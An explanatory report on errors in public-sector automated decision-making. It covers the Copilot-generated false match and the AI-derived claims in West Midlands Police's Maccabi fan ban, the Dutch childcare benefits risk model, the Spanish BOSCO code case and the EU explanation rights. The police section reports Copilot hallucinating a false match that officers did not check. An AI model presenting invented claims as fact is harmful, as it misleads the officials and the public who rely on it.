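The decisive evidence came from interviews with people junior to Guildford. Cooke's inspectors conducted 20 interviews, obtained about 200 documents and watched recordings of meetings. Guildford told both the inspectors and the MPs that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee told the inspectors "in clear terms" that the false match came from Copilot. The interviewee called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. Guildford said he found out about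 Copilot while the force was responding to the inspection.

Cooke sent his preliminary findings to the Home Secretary on 14 January. He listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. Several of the others were worse:

- The police claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that a Maccabi fan had been the victim, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group.
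- The police claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Dutch commanders said 1,200, and thought they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption".
- The police described serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers. Official Dutch reports recorded an alleged assault on one driver, along with damage to other taxis.
- The police reported injuries to several Dutch officers. The Dutch police knew of one, who had suffered hearing loss.

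Cooke attributed the overall pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Nearly all the errors about Amsterdam made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. The force had also consulted only the Dutch police, not forces elsewhere in Europe that had dealt with the fans more recently. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced the recommendation.

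Confirmation bias explains the West Ham error less well. The intelligence manager searched while the force still expected to admit the fans, and the result did not make the fans look bad. The simpler explanation is that nobody checked it. There is also little sign that officers trusted Copilot more than they would have trusted a person, since they were just as uncritical of claims from colleagues.

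In his inspection, Cooke could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said, because nobody had recorded the call of 1 October and the original notes were gone. But officers had emailed the Copilot result and copied it into plans, so Guildford could date the search precisely. Middle East Eye reported complaints, including from Jewish Voice for Liberation, a group critical of Israel, that Cooke had neglected Muslim voices. This criticism bears more on his judgement of how fairly the police treated different communities than on his finding about Copilot, which rests on the force's own admission.

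### What the committee added in February

On 22 February 2026 the Home Affairs Committee reported that Copilot's role had been larger than Cooke's letter suggested. The MPs had seen confidential evidence that some of the police's key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated this false information to the safety advisory group and the committee. An AI search had also produced some of the questionable material in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, which the group's chair received six days before the ban.

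| Date in October 2025 | What the police gave the group | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Oral briefing | Not materially inaccurate, apart from a claim about flags |
| 10 | Letter to the chair | False or unbalanced claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 | Oral briefing, followed by the advice to ban the fans | No mention of the false match; errors in the letter not repeated |
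| 24 | Written report for the "fresh consideration" | The false match, and claims about Amsterdam that were partly AI-generated |

The letter of 10 October means that AI may have influenced the original ban. The chair had asked for a better rationale, and part of what he received came from AI. The published evidence does not show how much the AI material mattered, because the committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot, and the police had already favoured excluding the fans before they sent the letter.

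The findings of Cooke and the MPs are compatible. Cooke described his views as preliminary and expected more information to emerge. The MPs saw further evidence from the force and agreed with him about confirmation bias. Officers could have got a false claim from AI and kept using it because of confirmation bias, even though they had read the official Dutch reports. The new evidence makes it less likely that AI contributed only a single harmless error, which is one way to read Cooke's letter.

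### The consequences

The first consequences came before the MPs reported. On 14 January, Mahmood told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford, but that any further action against him would follow a separate statutory process, according to Parallel Parliament. He retired that month with a payment reported in the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*.

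The force also blocked Copilot, though more than 20 other police forces were still using it, according to GB News' *Police STILL working with AI tool used to support Maccabi fan ban*. The search was already unauthorised, so a technical block is a stronger safeguard than a rule. But it would not have stopped officers from exaggerating what the Dutch police had told them. Staff at another force could also make the same mistake with a different chatbot.

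The Home Affairs Committee's report made no recommendations specifically about AI. The MPs asked the force to promote transparency and attention to detail. They wanted the government to bar elected politicians from safety advisory groups, because councillors who had campaigned against the match had sat on this one. They also proposed that the government consider a way to refer unusually sensitive cases to a higher level. In *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the leader of Birmingham City Council welcomed the report and accepted that the council had work to do.

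The government responded on 29 April. It was already reviewing its guidance to safety advisory groups, partly to help them challenge the evidence they receive. It declined to introduce a formal process for referring cases upwards until officials had studied the idea further. It agreed that members should be chosen for their expertise but left local councils to decide whether to include politicians.

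The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) began its own investigation in January and has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a member of staff for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The member of staff is alleged to have obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report of 24 October. The IOPC says disciplinary proceedings will not necessarily follow. It also says the report "underpinned" the ban, although the ban was already eight days old on 24 October.

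The inspectorate published its wider findings in early September. It called on the government to review public safety arrangements for events (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

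## Why the Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to stop

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for years and made them repay their childcare benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros each. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to help choose which claims to check, so the scandal has become a standard example of harm from AI. But the repayment rules that ruined families were older than the model, and officials also pursued many parents without its help.

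Most of the checks that might have stopped the scandal were in place. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, blames legislators and judges as well as the tax authority.

### How the model selected claims

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even honest parents can end up owing money.

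In spring 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to collect Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded more checks before payment. From April 2013 to November 2019 the benefits office ran its "risk classification model" every month on new and changed claims for childcare and housing benefit.

The model learned from past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model gave each new claim points on several dozen indicators, some with more weight than others, and added up the points to produce a risk score. Low-scoring claims went through automatically, and the highest-scoring ones went to staff, who could not see the reasons for the score.

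An official list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, shows that the risk classification model's inputs changed from year to year. They included the distance between home and the childcare provider, the number of times a parent had moved, the parent's outstanding debts and the number of people registered at the address. From at least March 2016 to October 2018, the model also used whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. Officials added this indicator because of what they had found in earlier checks.

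Lacking Dutch citizenship could not trigger a check on its own, but it made one more likely when combined with other indicators. The government told Amnesty that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, because the question divides people by nationality even if it ignores which foreign nationality they hold.

When a claim received a high score, a reviewer decided it and could ask for documents before approving, changing or stopping the benefit. The office delayed payment on a new claim until the review was done. If a parent had reported a change to an existing claim, the office kept paying the old amount in the meantime.

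### How a small error could cost a year's benefit

The review was dangerous mainly because of the "all or nothing" rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and if they paid too little or could not document a payment, the benefits office could reduce their entitlement for the whole year to zero.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the state covers 90%. The parent receives €10,800 and owes the provider the other €1,200, but pays only €1,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay the full €10,800. If the state instead covered 90% of the €11,800 the provider actually received, the parent would repay €180. Poorer parents were told to repay more because they had received more.

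Parents whom officials suspected of intent or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income. They had to clear the debt in 24 equal instalments, which in this example would be €450 a month. Those who could not pay risked losing their car or home. Amnesty found that the office applied the label of "intent or gross negligence" by default to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000, without checking their intent. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

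The office also had a financial reason to be strict. It received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect payments. A special team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, looked for childcare agencies that might be organising fraud. The benefits office then stopped payments to a suspected agency's customers as a group, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually.

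### How much harm the model caused

Amnesty considers the model a form of racial profiling, though it describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal.

The government's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), suggests that the model directly affected only a minority of the victims. The model selected almost 93,000 claims from more than 80,000 people, and about 26,000 of the claims were for childcare. About 5,500 of those people were also recognised victims of the scandal, which is about one in eight of the 44,000 people who had received compensation by 2026, although the two counts come from different dates.

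Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected claims. This could mean that the model was good at finding errors, or that strict reviewers could find something wrong in most files. Reviewing a random sample of claims under the same rules would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The study compared how staff handled claims the model selected with how they handled claims chosen for other reasons. For childcare benefits, the comparison group was parents who received unusually large amounts.

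| Childcare claims in the sample | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff telephoned the parent or someone else involved | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after a missing or incomplete reply | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff marked the parent's future claims for manual review | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The parent was later a recognised victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

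The two groups had nearly identical numbers of victims, which suggests that a review was about as likely to harm a claimant however the office had chosen the claim. The study found no sign that reviewers treated the model's selections more harshly overall. The office sent few reminders to either group, although the law required it to send one before it stopped a benefit.

The study has several weaknesses. Employees of the benefits office examined the files, although two professors oversaw the design and results. The researchers did not ask whether the model had selected the right people or whether individual decisions were lawful. They also chose equal numbers of files for each type of outcome, so the share of victims in the sample does not apply to all selected claims.

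Officials gave the label of intent or gross negligence to about 12% of the childcare benefit claims that the model selected, but to less than 1% of the housing benefit claims. The same kind of selection was much more dangerous for childcare claims, where the sums were larger and a debt above a certain amount could trigger the label automatically.

The model's selection may still have caused harm. In a 2022 letter to parliament, the junior finance minister reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The minister also disclosed that officials had passed risk scores to fraud investigators, so counting only the claims the model selected may understate its influence. The consultancy PwC later found that sharing the scores with outside partners had not directly led to benefit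 cuts.

The evidence suggests that the model influenced which families faced the harsh rules, and the rules determined how much those families lost. Removing the model in 2013 would have spared some families, and the discrimination was wrong in itself. But the all-or-nothing rule would have remained, and officials would have kept stopping benefits for whole groups.

### Parliament's law and the court's reading of it

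It was awkward for Parliament to object because it had passed the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted the benefits office to work like a machine, and exceptions would get in the way. MPs considered adding the clause themselves but did not pursue it, and the law took effect in 2005.

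The Council of State also has a judicial division, the highest court for benefit disputes. This court gave the tax authority the precedent it wanted for its strict approach. For years the judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule and declined to use general principles of good administration, such as proportionality, to protect parents. The House of Representatives committee concluded that the courts had helped keep the practice going and had made it harsher than the law required.

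Unlike the Australian tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals, the Dutch court could set a binding precedent, and it did so in the government's favour. It changed its position on 23 October 2019, when it ruled that officials could reduce the benefit in proportion to the error. In November 2021 the judicial division published a study of its own decisions, acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long and apologised.

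Few parents reached a court. People filed 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals over the 93,000 claims that the model selected. Objections, which ask the office to reconsider, often succeeded. In the 2024 study's sample of childcare claims selected by the model, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. The office could have treated that success rate as a warning.

### Warnings from the ombudsman and a government lawyer

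Ministers had heard about the large repayments years earlier. Lodewijk Asscher, then social affairs minister, received letters from affected parents in December 2013 and June 2014. In August 2013 his officials had called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents whom childcare agencies had misled with offers of "free childcare".

On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose payments the benefits office had stopped as a group after investigating their childcare agency. He found this treatment disproportionately harsh. He could only make recommendations, but he identified the injustice much more clearly than his Australian counterpart did in a report on Robodebt that year.

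The government treated the 232 families as an isolated case. Menno Snel, who became the junior minister for the tax authority in October 2017, told the inquiry that he began to doubt this only in March 2019. The number in the ombudsman's report may have made the wider problem easier to miss, which was that the same rules applied to every parent who received the benefit.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised managers that the office had acted wrongly towards the affected families and should compensate them. The managers did not follow her advice and, as with Robodebt, the early legal warning stayed inside the organisation. Parliament did not learn of her memo until 2020.

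### How journalists and MPs got the documents

The scandal became widely known in 2018 through reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. Their journalists, notably Jan Kleinnijenhuis and Pieter Klein, used leaked documents and official records. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten repeatedly asked for files and explanations. Omtzigt had asked about the use of nationality as early as July 2013.

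The inquiry found that officials had given late or incomplete information to MPs, people making freedom of information requests and courts to achieve a particular legal or political outcome. Parliament, the press and the courts were supposed to be separate checks, but they all depended on the same organisation's files, so a false or incomplete answer could weaken all three.

Persistence helped because journalists and MPs could compare each disclosure with the government's next answer. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the special fraud investigations had not used the model. It corrected this in April 2022, after more questions from the media and almost two years after the office had abandoned the model. Officials had added risk scores to these investigations and had also used them in work on terrorist financing.

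### What the data protection authority found

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office was recording parents' second nationalities and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. The regulator asked the tax authority, which replied in July that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch parents and did not use nationality to select claims. The head of the benefits office did not correct that reply until April 2019.

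That month the regulator's investigators visited the office, demanded documents, questioned staff and inspected the computer systems directly. Their power to inspect the systems mattered because the written answer had been false. Even so, more than three years passed between the tip and the report of July 2020.

The regulator found three violations:

- The office kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it did not need. Computable, a technology news site, reports that its systems still held such data on 1.4 million people in May 2018.
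- The risk model used citizenship as an indicator. The regulator considered this unnecessary and discriminatory.
- Officials used nationality when searching for organised fraud, which was also discriminatory. In one case, suspicions about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian claimants.

The Ghanaian investigation involved database searches by officials, not the self-learning model. A ban on the model alone would not have prevented it.

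The finance minister accepted the findings. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) set the fine at €2.75 million. In 2022 the regulator fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist that held information on more than 244,000 people. Both fines were small for a finance ministry and came out of public funds.

Regulators and ministers took even longer to recognise a less obvious link to nationality. At parliament's request, the government published details of the model in late 2021. One indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the Dutch state issues at birth or after someone moves to the country. According to the accompanying data protection assessment, officials used this indicator to see how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The benefits office adopted that assessment only in March 2021, eight months after it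 stopped using the model. With an assessment before 2013, someone might have noticed the problem in time to remove the indicator.

### Two inquiries and a government's resignation

The first parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. It reported on 17 December that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". Snel had resigned a year earlier. On 15 January 2021 the whole government resigned as a gesture of responsibility, according to DutchNews (2021). Prime minister Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, and his party won the most seats at the election in March.

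Parliament had asked the committee to investigate what ministers knew about the harsh recovery methods, but had excluded blacklists and nationality-based risk profiles from its remit. The government therefore resigned over the anti-fraud policy rather than the algorithm.

A second, broader inquiry into 30 years of anti-fraud policy began public hearings in September 2023 (DutchNews, 2023). Its report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law", appeared on 26 February 2024. The MPs found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. They also criticised officials for confusing the risk of a mistake, which the model was originally meant to detect, with the risk of fraud.

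The committee also examined factors other than computers. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) describes how digitisation and budget cuts left people with less help to fill in forms, while tougher laws punished the resulting mistakes.

### Compensation in 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It initially expected a few thousand victims, but 44,000 people have received compensation. The budget is heading towards €12 billion, and thousands of objections are still undecided, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the minister in charge.

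Palmen wants to finish by the end of 2027, but parents can also claim for further damage such as ill health, and those cases are slow. Four in five choose a foundation that was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026. It needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Palmen told MPs in October that each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) describes a bill the government sent to parliament that month to clarify the procedures and deadlines.

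In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 recipients of compensation had not been victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises the findings. The government had compensated these parents because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without sending a letter first. Records showed that many had received one. Officials raised this from the start, but successive ministers blocked the use of the records, partly because they feared seeming to mistreat parents again.

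The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but replied that nobody could determine the number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If *NRC*'s sources are right, the government made a similar mistake twice by treating a large group alike and disregarding evidence about individuals. The number of recognised victims would then also be an unreliable measure of the harm that the model or the recovery rules caused.

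### What has changed for algorithms

The benefits office permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law. The office still considers automated selection necessary, since it cannot check every claim by hand. At the end of 2024, it was piloting a new model for housing benefit but had not finished assessing the model's effects on human rights and privacy. The assessments are meant to be finished before regular use. Amsterdam took a similar approach when it tested its own welfare fraud model.

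The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has supervised the tax authority more closely since mid-2024 (*BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers*, 2026). In July 2025 it concluded that the tax authority's risk analysis database, RAM, had also involved unlawful and discriminatory processing. A month later, five years after the childcare findings, it urged the tax authority to draw up a plan for testing whether its automated selection tools comply with the law (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

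Amnesty called in 2021 for a public register of government algorithms, and the government launched one in December 2022. It works much like Britain's transparency register, but public bodies had no general legal duty to use it when it launched. When the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed central government in 2024, only 5% of the 433 AI systems it counted were in the register. Public bodies have added entries since then, but the number of missing systems can't be worked out from the number of entries. According to Privacy-Web, Amnesty wants compulsory registration for algorithms that select people or profile them for risk in areas such as fraud prevention.

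A compulsory register would make it harder to hide a model like the one used for childcare benefits, but much would depend on how detailed its entries were. An entry stating that the model used "several dozen indicators" to find possible errors would have been accurate but revealed nothing about nationality. The full list of indicators, with the reason for each, showed why the citizen service number mattered.

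## The right to see decision criteria in Spain and the European Union

The Dutch government published its model's indicators only after the benefits office had stopped using the model. In Spain, the non-profit Civio requested the source code (the instructions programmers write for a computer) of a program that was still in use. The program, BOSCO, checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Civio made its request in September 2018, and seven years later Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to hand over the code.

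BOSCO applies fixed rules and does not learn from data, so it is simple automation rather than AI in the usual sense. This makes it a relatively easy case for openness, because the code should match the published eligibility rules and a programmer can compare the two. A model that learns from data contains no such list of rules. EU law gives people a different right, to an explanation of the result in their own case, and that right does extend to these models.

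### How Civio found errors in BOSCO

The energy ministry provides BOSCO, but electricity suppliers operate it. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the supplier enters the details of everyone in the applicant's household, and the program shows a green or red flag, which the supplier must follow. The program gives no reasons for a red flag. The court accepted that suppliers did not need to see an applicant's private circumstances, but the ministry gave applicants no other way to learn why they were refused.

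Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts how the organisation became suspicious when dozens of people whom BOSCO had wrongly refused phoned for help. Civio had built a simpler online tool with the Spanish competition regulator to help people apply. After the calls, it asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how it worked.

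The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, a public body that handles disputes over access to information. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The ministry supplied a description of what the program was meant to do and test cases showing how it would treat different kinds of applicant.

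Civio used these documents to find two faults in BOSCO. The software refused the discount to some widows who were entitled to it, and it required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention. Only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount at the time. Civio blamed the low uptake on the complicated application process and poor information as well as the software, so the figure does not show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

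The first court to hear the case considered the claim of errors unfounded. It also thought the documents already showed how BOSCO worked, which was a reasonable argument against releasing the code, since Civio had found the faults without it. But a specification describes the program that officials ordered. If a programmer implements it incorrectly, the program can reject people who qualify even though the specification is correct. The Tribunal Supremo concluded that, without seeing the code, nobody could check in detail whether BOSCO followed the law.

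### The copyright and security arguments

The government argued that it owned the copyright in BOSCO and that others could copy the program if they obtained the code. Civio replied that Spanish law excludes regulations and official acts from copyright. In its view, BOSCO had become the regulation in practice, because it turned the legal rules into the formula that decided each case.

The Tribunal Supremo rejected Civio's argument and held that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program protected by copyright, which Civio had conceded by the time of the hearing. However, Spanish transparency law does not let a public body refuse a request merely because copyright exists. The body must weigh the harm from disclosure against the public interest in access and show that refusal is proportionate.

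The court gave copyright little weight. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to sell it. The court added that the government could reduce the risk of copying by making Civio sign an agreement on how it would use the code, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality.

The security argument was more serious. BOSCO is connected to tax and social security databases and handles information about disability and gender violence. The official whose unit managed the system warned that an attacker could study the code for a flaw nobody else knew about, then read or alter personal data undetected. He also suggested that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, a claim that Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlighted. The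 National Cryptologic Centre, a government security agency, advised that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

Two lower courts accepted this evidence and refused access. The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen their factual finding that disclosure carried a risk, but it disagreed that the risk was enough to justify refusal. The agency's warning applied to every program, so if it were enough, no one could ever obtain source code from the state. The law required the lower courts to weigh the risk against the public interest, and they had not done so.

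The Tribunal Supremo weighed the risks of disclosing BOSCO's source code against the case for access, and ruled for Civio. The code contained no personal data. Designers can foresee most security risks and protect against them, and outside scrutiny can expose flaws that the government has missed. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. BOSCO affected people who needed help with their bills, gave no reasons for its decisions and could repeat one error across thousands of applications. There was no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

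This reasoning does not prove that publishing BOSCO's code would be safe. Publication may help reviewers find a flaw, but an attacker could find it first or exploit it before the ministry repairs it. The court's stronger point was procedural, that the government had described a general danger without showing how serious it was for this program. An agency with evidence of a specific weakness might have a better case for withholding code, at least until it fixed the weakness.

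Civio (2025) maintains that the ruling applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. The court was more cautious, holding that transparency "may require, on occasions" access to source code. It relied on two facts about BOSCO, which belonged to the state and determined a social right automatically. A company that had licensed a risk model to a ministry would have a stronger copyright claim, and a tool that only advised officials would not determine a right automatically.

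### Whether the government has released the code

The judgment of 11 September 2025 gave Civio a right to the code, but Civio stated in its management report for 2025 that it had still not received the code at the end of the year. It listed enforcing the judgment among its aims for 2026.

There is little sign that the position has changed. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, a public collection of documents from the case, includes the specification, the test cases and the judgment, but not the code. The government could still have given Civio the code on condition that it remain confidential. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, August 2026) describes a €25,000 grant to help Civio prepare new requests about other algorithms, record how agencies resist them and choose two or three cases to take to court.

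Delay of this kind is common in Spain. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. A public body that ignores a ruling often faces no consequences, while the applicant has to pay for further legal action. By the time an applicant obtains the code, the agency may have replaced the version it used to make the disputed decisions.

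### When a score counts as the decision

Civio did not have to give a reason for its request or show that BOSCO had affected it. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives rights to the person whose data an organisation has used. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can try to avoid this restriction by having a human make the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered how far an organisation can avoid the restriction this way.

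SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from the company. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the result. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

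The Court of Justice examined the three conditions in Article 22. First, there had to be a decision, and the court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the process had to be automated, which nobody seriously disputed. Third, the result had to affect the person significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

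The court's main reason was that, under any other reading, the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. Many public bodies that buy scores from contractors are in the lender's position.

The ruling does not ban scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Public bodies will usually rely on a law, and their automated decisions are then allowed only if its safeguards are suitable.

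*SCHUFA* concerned private lending, but Article 22 applies to public bodies too. In November 2024, the Spanish data protection agency similarly classified the BOSCO program as an automated decision, even though a supplier's employee passes on the result. That case is easy because the supplier has no choice. The test is harder to apply to the Dutch childcare model, because staff cut or stopped the benefit in most of the claims it selected, but did so after conducting their own review. The Court of Justice did not specify how often a human must depart from a score before the score no longer counts as the decision. An agency's records of how often its officials disagree with the system would therefore be important evidence.

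### What explanation a person can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that fall under Article 22. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, suggested that the customer could not afford it.

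The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give the customer an explanation, and an Austrian court agreed that the company had not said enough. But the Vienna city office responsible for enforcing the decision refused to act because it thought the company had already complied. The customer challenged this refusal, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to explain.

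The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. For example, a company might explain that a customer would have passed without the two unpaid bills on their file.

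The Court of Justice then dealt with trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the company's interest against the person's in each case and decide how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court of Justice held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

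This procedure prevents a company from deciding for itself whether its claim to secrecy is valid, and it lets someone independent examine the factors and weights even if the person affected never sees them. Its weakness is that the person must first ask for an explanation, doubt the answer and find the time to complain, which is a lot to expect when only a €10 phone contract is at stake.

The Spanish and EU rulings are compatible because Civio wanted to check the program for everyone, while the Austrian customer wanted to understand one refusal. The Tribunal Supremo noted that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision neither requires nor rules out providing source code.

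### Articles 27 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two rights or duties that apply even when a human really makes the decision. Both concern "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and for many purposes in policing, migration, education and employment.

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system and for how long, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do to them. They must also set out who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify a regulator of the results. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database. Most of the database is open to the public, but entries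 on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

Like British transparency records and the impact assessments that Canada publishes, the summary will describe a system in general and not how it treated a particular person. The body assesses its own project, as under data protection law, and Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the assessment. Under these rules, Dutch officials might have had to write down why they were using citizenship as an indicator, but the same officials would have judged whether the reason was good enough.

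Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so it mainly fills the gap left by the GDPR. If an official considered a risk score but did not draw strongly on it, the claimant could still ask what part the score had played.

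The two articles have significant gaps. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so BOSCO probably falls outside it. The boundary is debatable. *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, by Quintana Carretero, the judge who wrote the BOSCO ruling, counts programs built on predetermined rules as a branch of AI. The list of high-risk uses also leaves out many government decisions. If a European agency used a chatbot to choose which humanities grants to cancel, as American officials did in 2025, neither article would obviously apply.

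The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that contains Article 27, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare. The proposal did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, although Article 86 relies on the high-risk category defined in the same chapter as Article 27. Article 113 of the Act, as amended, determines when each duty applies. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make most high-risk systems already in use comply, so some older systems could remain exempt from these duties for years.

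### What each kind of disclosure tells a refused applicant

An invented case shows how much the type of disclosure matters. Suppose an agency gives a heating grant to households that score at least 60 points, with 40 points for a low income and 25 for a dependent child. Ana, a widow with a low income and one child, should score 65 and receive the grant. But the agency's computer program counts a child only if two parents have consented to a check of their records. Ana's husband is dead, so the program gives her only 40 points and rejects her application.

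| What Ana receives | What she can learn | What she still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The published rules: income and children count | She has the kind of household the grant is for | Whether she has enough points |
| The weights: 40 for income, 25 for a child, 60 to pass | She should have scored 65, so the refusal looks wrong | What went wrong |
| The source code | The program requires two parents' consent, which affects every widowed parent | What data the agency held about her |
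| An individual reason: "You scored 40. We counted no children." | Her child is missing from the calculation, and including the child would change the result | Why the child is missing, and whether others have the same problem |

The reason for her own refusal is the most useful to Ana, because she can send the agency her child's birth certificate and ask for a new decision. But if the agency corrects her score by hand, much as the Australian tribunal corrected Robodebt cases one at a time, the program will keep refusing other widowed parents. The source code could help all of them, but only if someone who understands it reads it. The code would not reveal a mistake in Ana's own file, such as the wrong income.

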